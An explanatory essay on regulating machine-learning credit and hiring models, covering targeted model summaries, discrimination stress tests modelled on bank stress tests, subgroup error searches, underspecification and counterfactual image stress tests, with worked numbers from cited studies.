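The only change is that the disagreement replaces the firm's model. This follows from Theorem 1, because the expression is the regulator's loss when it allows complex models, and a sensible regulator picks the variables that minimize that loss. In the hiring example, the agnostic explainer would describe degrees, which account for most of the variation in scores, while the targeted explainer would describe gaps.

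Gillis and colleagues give an even smaller example in their 2025 paper. A lender can use a risky lending rule, a conservative one or an imprecise one that merely adds noise. When a downturn is certain, the lender earns 2 from the risky rule and 1 from the conservative one, while the regulator's payoffs are −1 and 2. Both get nothing from the imprecise rule. Suppose the regulator's tool can sort the rules into only two groups. A tool that sorts by overall similarity might put the risky and conservative rules together, since both are competent, and the regulator then can't stop the lender from choosing the risky one. A tool that separates the risky rule from the other two is enough, even though it doesn't distinguish the conservative rule from the imprecise one, because the lender has its own reasons to avoid the imprecise rule.

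For disparities between groups, Blattner and colleagues work out what the disagreement looks like. Let $\lambda$ be the regulator's penalty for each point by which the majority's average score exceeds the minority's. Let $p$ be the majority's share of all applicants and $p(x)$ its share among applicants with record $x$. Then the regulator's preferred model is

$$f^R(x) = f^F(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2p(1-p)}\left(p(x) - p\right)$$

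The regulator wants lower scores for people whose records are more typical of the majority, and higher scores for people whose records are more typical of the minority. The model doesn't need to know anybody's group to do this. (To apply Theorem 1 here, one squares the fraction in front. The paper prints it unsquared, which appears to be a slip.)

The targeted explainer should therefore describe the variables that best predict group membership, which are the proxies an input ban would try to remove. Under this policy, the lender keeps these variables, and the regulator controls how much the predictions vary with them.

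### The credit card study

Blattner and colleagues tried these policies on about 300,000 American credit bureau files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. They used 80% of the files to build models to predict whether each person would repay over the next two years, and tested the models on the rest. The complex models were boosted trees with 518 variables, while the simple models were linear formulas with five. Each explainer also had five variables.

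There are about 300 billion ways to choose five variables from 518, so the researchers used a lasso regression to find a good set rather than the best one. They also had no real lender to regulate, so they trained the models that a lender and a regulator would each prefer and calculated the lender's response from Proposition 1.

The table gives the results for a regulator concerned with disparities. The approval gap is the difference between the majority's and the minority's approval rates, in percentage points, when the lender approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 85%. The score gap is the difference between the two groups' average predicted chance of repaying. The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0.

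| Model | Approval gap | Score gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 4.6 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Lender's complex model, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Lender's complex model, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Lender's simple model | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Regulator's preferred complex model | −2.3 | 0.9 | 0.1077 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

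With the targeted explainer, the approval gap practically disappears, and the model still predicts better than either simple model. Both sides therefore do better than they would under a simplicity rule, whichever of them picks the simple model. (In their introduction, Blattner and colleagues write that the simple model reduces the gap by only 1.0 points. In their results the lender's simple model reduces it by 2.8 points, and 1.0 is the gap that remains under the regulator's.)

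Which option does better on disparity depends on the measure. The regulator in the theory cares about the score gap, which is slightly smaller with its preferred simple model (3.5 points) than with the targeted explainer (4.0). The regulator still prefers the targeted explainer overall because predictions are much more accurate with it.

Targeting also adds less than the approval column suggests. The results imply that the regulator's penalty is roughly 0.31 times the score gap. Adding that to the error gives the regulator a total loss of about 0.125 with no constraint, 0.117 with the agnostic explainer and 0.115 with the targeted one. Most of the benefit therefore came from constraining some summary of the model, with a smaller gain from choosing the summary well.

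One reason may be that the search for variables was imperfect. Two of the five targeted variables were practically duplicates, because both recorded missing data about the person's newest card, one for its balance and the other for its credit line. A better search could have replaced one of them with a different variable.

The constraint also considerably reduces the predictive power of the lender's model. A model that gave everybody the same score would have an error of about 0.130. The lender's unconstrained model removes 28% of that error, and the model with the targeted explainer removes 21%. The constraint therefore loses about a quarter of the unconstrained model's improvement, though Blattner and colleagues describe the loss in predictive power as small. A regulator that wants smaller gaps may find this loss acceptable, since its own preferred model removes only 17% of the error.

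### How weak was the simple model?

The comparison with simple models depends heavily on the limit of five variables. Blattner and colleagues also report that a linear model using all 518 variables has an error of 0.0959, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. Switching from trees to a linear formula therefore accounts for only about 15% of the accuracy lost by the lender's simple model, and cutting the number of variables accounts for the rest.

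The linear model shows that the benefit of complexity here came mostly from using more information, and much less from curves and interactions. But with 518 weights it is hardly transparent, so it doesn't support the case for simple models. Another benchmark uses a commercial credit score as its only input and has an error of 0.1031, which equals the targeted result and is clearly better than the five-variable model. The score summarises many facts about a borrower, though, and somebody would have to examine how it does so.

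A fairer test might use a carefully designed scorecard with a few dozen inputs. Blattner and colleagues run something close to this. They repeat the exercise with ten and twenty variables in both the simple models and the explainers, and find the same general pattern.

Their summaries aren't always easy to read either. In the agnostic summary of the lender's model, the number of accounts that were ever 60 days late has a weight of −0.27, so more late accounts appear to go with a lower risk of default. On its own, though, this number is positively correlated with default. The weight is negative because the summary also includes the percentage of accounts ever late, which carries much of the same information and has a positive weight. A regulator can easily enforce such weights, but an examiner who read them as the lender's reasons would be misled.

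The agnostic explainer mostly picked records of late payment and debt collection, which help predict default. The targeted explainer picked variables that are more informative about group membership. These describe people's access to credit and how they use it, such as the average credit limit on their cards and whether they tend to pay off the balance.

### A regulator worried about a downturn

In their second application, Blattner and colleagues imagined a regulator that cares only about how well the model predicts in a bad economy, and a lender that puts 20% of the weight on the bad economy and 80% on the good one.

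The researchers had no data from an actual downturn to test this on, so they added 50,000 people whom card issuers had recently refused and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The targeted explainer then describes the variables that best identify those people.

In the table below, the regulator's loss is the error in the bad economy. The lender's loss is the weighted average of the errors in both economies, calculated from the figures that Blattner and colleagues report.

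| Model | Error in good economy | Error in bad economy (regulator's loss) | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, no constraint | 0.0932 | 0.1778 | 0.110 |
| Lender's complex model, agnostic explainer | 0.1231 | 0.1564 | 0.130 |
| Lender's complex model, targeted explainer | 0.1246 | 0.1555 | 0.131 |
| Lender's simple model | 0.1044 | 0.1959 | 0.123 |
| Regulator's preferred simple model | 0.1333 | 0.1752 | 0.142 |

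The regulator gains from either explainer. Whether the lender gains depends on who would otherwise choose the simple model's weights. If the regulator would choose them, as Theorem 1 assumes, the targeted explainer reduces the lender's loss from 0.142 to 0.131. But a rule that only requires a simple model would normally let the lender choose the weights. The lender's loss would then be 0.123, so it would prefer that rule to the targeted explainer. Blattner and colleagues write that both sides prefer the constrained complex models to any simple model, but these figures don't support that claim for the lender.

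Targeting made little difference this time because the two explainers chose similar variables. The people most exposed to the invented downturn had poor credit histories, which also predict default in general.

The effect on approvals was small too. In the bad economy, the unconstrained lender would approve 64.8% of the people who go on to default. It would approve 63.5% with the targeted explainer, and 62.1% even with the complex model the regulator prefers. Most of the improvement is in the accuracy of the scores, which could affect interest rates or credit limits but would barely change who gets a card.

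None of these numbers is a forecast of a recession, because real downturns raise default rates by different amounts for different borrowers, and accepted borrowers also default more often. The exercise shows that the method works when the regulator can say in advance which borrowers it is worried about.

### What simplicity costs elsewhere

The right side of Theorem 1 is the loss from using a simple model, which varies by setting. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) measures this loss in money for a company deciding which customers should get a promotion. A rule simple enough to explain to customers earned 7.5% less than the best complex rule, or about $2.3 million less for 10 million customers. The company lost less by learning the simple rule directly from the data than by training a complex rule and simplifying it afterwards. A regulator that requires simple models should therefore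 let firms learn them directly from the data.

A loss of that size might be acceptable when the firm and the regulator disagree badly. Gillis and colleagues list conditions in which a simplicity rule can be the better policy, including a small loss from simplicity, a severe disagreement, and a regulator that knows little about the training data. They observe that worries about existential risk from AI often combine some of these conditions.

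Theorem 1 also leaves out customers and competitors. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, model two competing firms that explain their algorithms' decisions to customers, and a policymaker that wants to maximise total welfare. They find that requiring full transparency can leave both firms and consumers worse off. The result doesn't transfer directly to explanations given to a regulator, but it is a second theoretical case in which the most complete explanation is not the best one to require.

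Rao proved that a short summary of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. Rao adds that regulators should not apply a single standard to every type of model, because the trade-off between length and error differs among them. A targeted explainer avoids part of this difficulty. Its summary can be badly wrong about most of the model because it only has to approximate what the two sides disagree about, which may be much simpler.

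### What the regulator has to know

The regulator therefore needs to know what it and the firm disagree about. A summary targeted at racial disparities does not protect against a lender that also underestimates risk in a downturn. Under Proposition 1, the firm does as it likes with everything outside the summary, and the regulator would see nothing unusual. Gillis and colleagues suggest that when a summary has too few variables to cover the disagreement, combining it with a ban on some of the other inputs may be best.

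A linear summary can also miss a disagreement about a variable it includes. In the hiring example, the company required an average penalty of 5 points for a gap. The manager could meet this by taking 5 points from everyone with a gap, or by taking 10 from graduates with a gap and none from the others. The company was happy with the uneven version because it agreed with the manager about how gaps and degrees interact, but the summary would have looked the same if they had disagreed.

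To set the required weights, the regulator needs data from the population the lender serves. In the disparity case, it can calculate the weights without building a complex model. It runs two ordinary regressions on the five summary variables, one to predict repayment and one to predict group membership, and combines them according to the size of its penalty. Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator knows the population, in order to isolate the effect of complexity. They show that a regulator with only a rough idea of the population can still choose variables that work well on average. But it could easily get the weights wrong, and the firm would still have to comply with them.

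The data must also include race, which credit files don't record. Blattner and colleagues inferred it from names and addresses. They note that this method more often misclassifies minority borrowers who live in mostly white areas, and that misclassified people tend to have higher incomes and more education. The approval gap of zero is therefore between inferred groups, and the gap between the real groups could be different. The researchers don't expect this to change their general conclusions, which seems reasonable for the ranking of the policies but less so for the exact size of each gap.

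If the regulator has data on race, it may not need the five variables. It could run the lender's model on people whose group it knows and limit the difference in average scores, without needing a description of how the model uses its inputs. Blattner and colleagues, following earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, recommend regulating group averages when group membership is available. In their model, the right limit would work better than any five-variable summary, even if the lender isn't allowed to use race as an input. The lender's most accurate way to meet the limit is to raise the scores of people whose records are typical of the minority group and lower the others, which produces the model the regulator prefers.

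## How does a stress test of an algorithm work?

A regulator can check a lender's model by running it on people whose group the regulator knows. Gillis and Spiess call this kind of check a "discrimination stress test". They took the idea from bank supervision.

### The bank stress test

The United States introduced bank stress tests in February 2009, during the financial crisis, and Congress later wrote them into law. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, describes a hypothetical recession, including how far output and house prices fall. It then estimates how much each large bank would lose, which helps determine how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses. In the 2026 test, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by 58% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

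Gillis and Spiess describe a system in which banks report how they would fare under the scenario. The Federal Reserve (2026) now collects data about banks' finances and calculates the losses with its own models. Either way, a regulator learns how banks would fare before a recession happens, and it can compare them because they all face the same scenario.

A lender's model is easier to test than a bank in one respect. A regulator can run the finished model on any record and observe the score, but it can only estimate what a bank would lose in a recession. Testing the model requires estimates only if the regulator also wants to know who would repay.

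### Running one rule on chosen people

The discrimination stress test has five steps:

1. The regulator chooses a test population, with a record for each person that includes their group.
2. It runs the lender's finished rule on each record and notes the predicted risk, price or decision.
3. It decides which differences between people are legitimate reasons for different results. People who are alike in those respects are "similarly situated".
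4. It sets a tolerance, which is the largest gap between similarly situated members of different groups that it will accept.
5. It compares the gap with the tolerance and judges whether the rule passes.

The regulator should settle the third and fourth steps before it sees any results, so that it can't choose them to get the answer it wants. Gillis (2022) adds that lenders could run the test themselves and report the results. According to *Big Data and Racial Bias* (Savchuk, 2019), Gillis and Spiess envisage a government clearinghouse that certifies algorithms, so that each company doesn't pick its own definition of fairness.

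Suppose a rule approves 90% of salaried applicants and 50% of self-employed ones, whatever their group. A regulator runs it on two test populations.

| Test population | Salaried share, group A | Salaried share, group B | Approval rate, group A | Approval rate, group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 75% | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Second | 75% | 25% | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |

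The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American job discrimination law, adopted a guideline in the late 1970s that works as a pass mark. The guideline generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. By that standard, the rule being tested passes on the first population and fails on the second. If group A stays 75% salaried, the rule passes whenever at least 35% of group B is salaried.

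### Which people should be in the test?

Gillis and Spiess found the same sensitivity in their simulated Boston mortgage data. They divided the applicants into those from Suffolk County, which covers some of the more urban parts of the metropolitan area, and those from more rural parts, and ran the same random forest on both sets. The racial groups had very similar distributions of predicted risk in the rural areas but quite different ones in Suffolk County.

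The model treats race the same way in both places, but the other characteristics it uses are more closely related to race in one than in the other. Gillis and Spiess show this difference in graphs but don't quantify it. Their example shows that the choice of population can change the test's conclusion, but not how often that would happen with real lenders.

The right population for a stress test depends on what the regulator wants to know. To learn how a lender will affect the communities it serves, the regulator should draw the sample from those communities. To look for racial disparities, it might choose people whose other characteristics correlate strongly with race.

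To compare lenders, a regulator should test them all on the same people. Records of actual loans don't allow this, because each lender attracts different applicants. If two lenders used the rule in the example, but one had applicants like the first population and the other had applicants like the second, their records would show gaps of 0 and 20 points. A regulator looking only at those records might conclude that the second lender had a worse rule.

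A stress test also doesn't require the lender to collect data on race, because only the regulator's sample needs to include it. American mortgage lenders have to record race, but other lenders have no equivalent duty, which makes discrimination in car loans or credit cards hard to detect.

That sample must also contain every input the model uses, which is a serious obstacle in practice. A regulator with ordinary credit files can't run a model that also uses applicants' bank transactions. It would have to collect those transactions for its test population or let the lender fill in the missing data, and each additional lender's model might require different data.

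The test also can't reveal whom a lender invites to apply. Gillis and Spiess note that it is unsuitable for detecting redlining, in which a lender avoids neighbourhoods with many minority residents. A redlining lender's rule could still treat everyone in the test population well.

### Who counts as similarly situated?

In the second population, the 20-point gap disappears if the regulator compares only people with the same type of employment. Salaried applicants have a 90% approval rate in both groups, and self-employed applicants have a 50% rate in both. So the rule passes only if employment type is a legitimate reason for different treatment.

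The data can't show whether employment type is a legitimate basis for lending decisions. Lenders would say that self-employed people have less predictable incomes. But if members of group B are self-employed because employers refuse to hire them, accepting employment type as a basis carries that discrimination into lending.

Gillis and Spiess give the example of a list containing income, credit score and time in the current job. The longer the list, the less likely a regulator is to find a disparity. If the list includes everything that predicts default, the model passes by definition, because any difference in its scores comes from something on the list. Yet Gillis and Spiess found little guidance in American cases or regulatory documents on what the list should include.

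Gillis distinguishes between people who are the same and people who should be treated the same. Two applicants who differ only in marital status might have different risks of default, but American lending law forbids lenders from treating them differently on that basis. A regulator therefore can't base the list of characteristics that justify different treatment on whatever predicts repayment. Gillis also warns that some obvious candidates for the list, such as credit scores, may be a source of disadvantage.

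Making such a list leaves the lender more freedom than restricting the model's inputs would. A model that used only the listed characteristics would pass automatically, but one that uses others can pass too, as long as they don't open a gap larger than the tolerance. For example, a history of paying rent on time probably wouldn't be on the list, but it could help people with short credit histories get loans.

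A regulator could instead compare the new rule with an older one. Suppose the lender's previous rule approved 80% of group A and 52% of group B. The new rule, which approves 80% and 60%, would still fail the four-fifths guideline, but it would narrow the gap between the groups by 8 percentage points. The lender Upstart made this kind of comparison for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, which reported the results in 2019. The baseline was a hypothetical model that used traditional application and credit file data and no machine learning.

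This avoids holding algorithms to a much stricter standard than the lending practices they replace. But Gillis warns that the old baseline would eventually become too easy to beat as lenders adopt better data and methods. The regulator would have to keep raising it.

### How big a gap, and how many people?

The four-fifths guideline is convenient for an example, but Gillis and Spiess don't use it for lending. Loans come at many prices, so there is often no single pass rate to compare, and courts have tended to overlook the guideline. Ratios can also give odd results when approval rates are very high or very low. Approval rates of 99% and 80% pass, although the second group is refused twenty times as often, while rates of 5% and 3.9% fail with a gap of only about one percentage point.

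Whatever form the tolerance takes, chance affects the result. A fixed rule gives the same answer each time, so there is no uncertainty about how it treats the people in the test. But those people usually stand for a larger population, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the approval rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people in each group, the standard error of the gap is

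$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If two groups have rates of 80% and 60%, the standard error of the 20-point gap is about 4.5 points with 200 people per group and about 1.4 points with 2,000. The usual 95% range for the gap is therefore about 11 to 29 points with the smaller sample and 17 to 23 with the larger.

Both samples clearly show a gap, but the smaller one is less reliable for deciding whether the rule meets the four-fifths guideline. With 200 people per group, about one sample in six would show a ratio of at least 0.8, so the rule would pass by luck. With 2,000 per group, that would happen about once in a thousand tests. A test can also wrongly fail a rule. A rule that approves 80% of one group and 66% of the other meets the guideline, but it would fail about 31% of tests with 200 people per group and about 6% with 2,000. A regulator that can't get a large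 sample has to decide which mistake is worse and move the pass mark to make it less likely.

Comparing only similarly situated people makes the shortage worse, because it divides the sample. With 200 people per group in the second population, the salaried comparison is between 150 people and 50, with a standard error of 4.9 points. The standard error for the self-employed is 8.2 points. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would divide the sample into up to 1,024 cells, many of them empty. In practice, the regulator would have to use a regression, which fills the empty cells with assumptions about how the characteristics combine.

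Testing every lender on the same people is fairer and also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose one lender's rule approves 60% of group B, and another's approves the same people plus a further 4% of the group. If the regulator tests each rule on a separate sample of 200, the standard error of the 4-point difference is 4.8 points, too large to detect the difference reliably. If it tests both rules on the same 200 people, the standard error is 1.4 points, because only people whom the two rules treat differently affect it.

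A rule can produce only a small gap between groups and still be a bad rule. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, point out that a court could equalise its predictions of reoffending between groups by tossing a coin for each defendant. A lender that approved people at random would also pass a discrimination stress test. The regulator therefore needs to check accuracy too, which requires a test population whose outcomes it knows.

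### Keeping the test population secret

Gillis and Spiess recommend that regulators keep the exact test data confidential. A lender that had the data could build a rule with a small gap for the people in it and a large one for everybody else. The recommendation again follows the bank stress test. The Federal Reserve published the general terms of that test but kept many details secret and changed them periodically, so that banks couldn't tailor their balance sheets to it.

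On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised changes meant to make its stress test more transparent. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the board voted 6–1 for the changes, which include asking for public comment on the scenarios and models every year. Michael Barr, who cast the vote against, co-wrote the textbook that Gillis and Spiess cite on the value of secrecy. He warned that the changes would significantly weaken the tests, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026). Banking associations, which had sued for more openness in 2024, argued that public scrutiny makes the tests more accurate and helps banks plan.

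For an algorithm, the regulator can largely satisfy both arguments by publishing the criteria and keeping the people in the sample secret. If a lender knows only the list of legitimate characteristics and the tolerance, its only reliable way to pass is to narrow the gap among borrowers generally. But a lender that fails learns little about why. Lopez-Paz and colleagues accept that showing a developer individual mistakes can help the developer fix them, though it also lets the developer tailor the model to those mistakes.

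Secrecy doesn't protect against repeated attempts. Suppose the regulator draws a new sample of 200 people per group each time, and a lender keeps resubmitting the rule with approval rates of 80% and 60%. The lender has about a two-thirds chance of passing at least once in six tries. Larger samples and a limit on resubmissions both reduce this chance.

### Altered inputs

A stress test can measure a gap between groups. An examiner can also change one fact in a record and compare the results, as researchers did with the fictitious résumés and the mortgage applications given to GPT-4 Turbo. With a stored model, the examiner can repeat the change on every record in the sample.

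This design is good at finding direct dependence on a particular input. A single pair of records can prove that the input can affect the score, without a representative sample or known outcomes. The design can also find behaviour that makes no sense. For example, an examiner might add one late payment to each of ten thousand records and list every case in which the predicted risk falls.

But the test is nearly useless for finding proxies. If race is not an input, changing it leaves every score the same, so the model passes even if its predictions differ as much between groups as they did in the Boston simulation. The examiner could also change neighbourhood or first name, but would then have to decide which other facts should change with them. Someone who had grown up in a different neighbourhood might have gone to a different school and have a different job and credit history. If the examiner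 changes only the address, the resulting profile may not match any real person. To change the related facts too, the examiner needs a theory of how one fact causes another.

The examiner sees only the effects of the changes they thought to make. A model with just 30 yes-or-no inputs has over a billion possible records, so nobody can test every change to the inputs of a realistic model. The examiner also needs a standard for passing. A legal ban on using a characteristic implies that changing it should not affect the score. For permitted inputs, the examiner has to say how large a change in the score is reasonable and in which direction.

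### Subgroups on a list, and subgroups found by searching

In a subgroup test, the examiner lists groups in advance, runs the model on members of each and compares a chosen measure, such as the approval rate or the share of good borrowers that the model rejects. The list should include combinations of traits. Suppose a model approves 60% of young women and older men and 80% of older women and young men, and the four groups are the same size. Women, men, young people and older people then each have a 70% approval rate, so only a test of the four combined groups reveals the difference.

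An algorithm can pass a subgroup test on one measure and fail it on another. Lopez-Paz and colleagues recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by other measures. Lopez-Paz and colleagues complain that the two sides argued about measures and paid little attention to the data. The data came from one county in Florida, so a tool that satisfied either side might still fail elsewhere.

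Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an examiner tests 20 groups separately, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% when the tests are independent. A stricter standard for each group reduces that chance but makes real problems in small groups harder to detect.

A program can instead search for the worst-performing group. The examiner runs the model on data about people whose outcomes are known and marks each prediction right or wrong. The program then looks for the combinations of characteristics where mistakes are most common, for example by training a small decision tree to predict the mistakes. It ignores groups below a minimum size. The examiner then measures the worst group's error rate again, using data about people who were not included in the search.

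Retesting on new people is essential because a group's high error rate can be due to chance. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, taken up to three at a time, define 9,920 groups. Suppose the model's true error rate is 10% in every group, and the sample includes 100 people from each. By chance alone, the worst group could easily have an error rate of 20%. That rate would fall back to about 10% on new people, whereas a real weakness would remain.

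Searching the data for groups with high error rates can uncover failures that nobody suspected, such as poor predictions for self-employed applicants who recently moved. The search can't find a group that the data's columns don't describe, and it needs outcomes, which lenders don't have for applicants they refused. The group it finds may have no legal protection. A regulator can set a maximum error rate for any group above a certain size, but somebody has to choose that size, and the test doesn't protect people in smaller groups.

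### Simulated recessions and hospital conditions

A model can also fail because conditions change. Gillis and colleagues give the example of a financial regulator that tests how a lending rule performs in an adverse scenario before deciding whether to permit it. The examiner has to translate the scenario into data and can do so in two ways.

One way to stress-test an algorithm is to change the mix of people or their inputs. Suppose a screening tool misses 5% of sick patients under 65 and 20% of older ones. Four-fifths of the sick patients in the vendor's sample are under 65, so the tool misses 8% overall. At a hospital where only 30% of sick patients are under 65, it would miss 15.5%. If the hospital's limit is 10%, the tool would pass on the vendor's sample but fail on the hospital's patients. The hospital can also change the inputs to match its working conditions, for instance by deleting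 laboratory results that usually arrive late and running the tool again.

The calculation assumes the tool works equally well on patients of the same age in both places. It also can't cover a type of patient missing from the vendor's sample.

The other way to run a stress test is to change how inputs relate to outcomes, which requires stronger assumptions. Blattner and colleagues did this in their downturn exercise by assuming that every recently refused person they added would default. If they had assumed that half of those people would repay, the lender's error in the bad economy would have been different, and testing before a downturn cannot establish which assumption is right.

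Whoever writes the scenario largely determines who passes, and a scenario can become milder in one respect and harsher in another. Between 2025 and 2026, the Federal Reserve reduced the imagined fall in output from 7.8% to 4.6% but increased the fall in commercial property prices from 30% to 39%. A bank with many office loans could do worse in the 2026 scenario despite its shallower recession. Using several scenarios helps. 凤凰网 reports that under the new American rules, banks with large trading books will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

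### Tests from different stakeholders

In these designs, one examiner usually chooses the cases. Lopez-Paz and colleagues, who worked at Meta's AI laboratory, propose letting anyone with an interest in a model, such as an activist group, a journalist or the company's own ethics team, collect examples that matter to them and set a pass mark, normally a minimum accuracy. The developer runs the model on each collection and reports whether it passed. The model counts as fair only with respect to a named set of tests, and only if it passes all of them. Anyone who encounters a claim of fairness should therefore ask which examples the model was tested on and who collected them.

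A test may contain a single example. If a model labels one photograph of a person as an animal, its average accuracy barely changes, but Lopez-Paz and colleagues consider such a mistake enough to make the whole system unacceptable. If a test of a thousand examples were split into a thousand tests, the model would have to get every example right. That requirement is reasonable for a mistake that should never happen, but not for predicting default, where even the best model will often be wrong.

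Outside testers can also bring information the developer lacked. A tool trained on rearrest records learns to predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Testing it on more arrest records won't expose this problem, but a tester with better evidence about who actually reoffended could, if such evidence exists. Testers also often don't need to record anyone's race, because they choose the examples directly.

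Lopez-Paz and colleagues would allow only real examples, because a hostile tester could invent records designed to make any model fail. Applied strictly, this rule would also exclude altered inputs and simulated recessions. The restriction makes sense when anyone may submit a test, but a regulator that builds its own tests and publishes its method has less reason to accept it.

The proposal doesn't settle whose pass mark should prevail. A bank supervisor might require a model to refuse most people who resemble past defaulters, while a consumer group might require it to approve most people with thin credit files. If many people fit both descriptions, no model can pass both tests. Lopez-Paz and colleagues deliberately avoid a single combined score. They want developers to list each result separately and the parties to discuss the conflicts. This is sensible when everyone wants to improve the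 model, but it doesn't give a regulator a way to decide whether to allow it.

They suggest that in lending and hiring, a failed test could also serve as evidence of unlawful discrimination. It would rarely be enough on its own. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) describe the three-part test that American fair lending law has used for decades. Showing a disparity is only the first part. The lender can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the other side can answer that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose.

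## Do stress tests predict what happens after deployment?

Regulators, hospitals and lenders usually use stress tests to forecast how a model will treat future patients and applicants. Predictive validity is the extent to which test results match results after deployment. The forecast can be wrong if the data the model receives differ from the test data (distribution shift), or if staff act on the scores in ways that nobody tested.

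### Models that tie on ordinary test data

Builders normally test a model on records set aside from the same source as its training data. Suppose nearly everyone in a lender's records who pays late also uses most of their card limit. A model that relies on late payments and one that relies on card use will do about equally well on the test. If card companies later double everybody's limits, people will use a smaller share of them, and the model that relies on card use will rate many risky people as safe, while the other will work as before. The lender cannot tell from the ordinary test which of the two models it has.

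D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that training starts from, then determine which model the builder gets, and the models fail in different ways. By contrast, when one skin cancer model relied on the ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions, the fault came from the data, and retraining on the same images would probably reproduce it every time.

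D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting point. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones, and so was its accuracy on photographs with a different kind of damage.

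A medical model that detects diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs showed a similar pattern. Ten copies of the model performed much alike on the ordinary test but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. There were only 287 such photographs, but the small sample did not easily explain the extra variation. The evidence from a model for skin conditions is weaker. Its accuracy varied between copies by more than chance would suggest for only one of the four skin types checked, and the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

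An examiner should therefore test the exact model that the firm will deploy. If the firm retrains it, even with the same program and data, the earlier result does not cover the new model. Underspecification also lets builders choose, from several trained copies, the one that does best on a stress test, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. This helps only if the stress test resembles conditions after deployment.

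### Predicting performance on a new scanner

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) checked how well two kinds of stress test predict a real change in performance. They trained 18 models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, one for each combination of three designs, three random starting points and two makes of scanner. Each model trained on images from only one make. The researchers then measured each model's performance on new images from the same make, on altered versions of those images, and on real images from the other make. In a good stress test, altering the images changes performance about as much as switching scanners does.

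One kind of test altered the X-rays in simple ways, such as increasing the contrast or adding blur. The other used a generator, a program trained on images labelled with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. The generator reduces an X-ray to a compact description, replaces the scanner label and redraws the image. The aim is to show how the same patient's X-ray would have looked on the other machine.

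The researchers repeated the exercise for patients of the other sex, for both changes at once, and for models that grade breast density in mammograms. The correlations below are between predicted and real changes in performance, and a correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Change | Correlation, generated images | Correlation, best simple alteration | Generated images predicted the right direction |
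|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, other scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-rays, other sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Chest X-rays, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms, other scanners | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. Performance fell when models moved from one make of scanner to the other and rose when they moved the opposite way, so a test that predicts only this difference will have a high correlation. Kendall's τ, a rank measure that is 1 when a test puts every pair of results in the right order and about 0 when it does no better than chance, was only 0.49. If all nine models had lost performance in one direction and gained it in the other, separating the two groups of results would by itself give 0.53.

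So the generated images seem to have predicted which move was dangerous, but not which of the nine models would handle it best. A hospital choosing between two vendors' tools needs that second prediction. The predictions were better for changes of sex, where τ was 0.70, too high for the grouping alone to explain. Stammel and colleagues report no significance tests because the results share designs and test images, and so are not fully independent.

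For mammograms, tests on generated images underestimated how far performance would fall. On one of the three new scanners, their estimates were off by an average of 0.031, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. That was barely better than the simple alterations, which had errors of 0.033 to 0.040. The generated images were much more accurate on another scanner, with an error of 0.003 against 0.013 for the best simple alteration, and slightly less accurate on the third.

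The generator's training data also included images from the scanners it was imitating, though not the test patients' images or any diagnoses. The method could therefore save a hospital the work of collecting diagnosed images from a new machine. But the hospital would still need some images from that machine, and the study doesn't test how well anyone can predict the effect of an unforeseen change. The real images came from the same archives as the familiar ones and had the same mix of diagnoses. In a working clinic that mix could change too, and doctors might respond to the model's advice.

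### Searching for the smallest gap

A lender with many equally accurate models can choose the one with the smallest measured gap between groups. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), warn that the gap may return when the lender uses the model on new applicants. Their term, short for discrimination-hacking, comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. A lender can d-hack deliberately or by accident.

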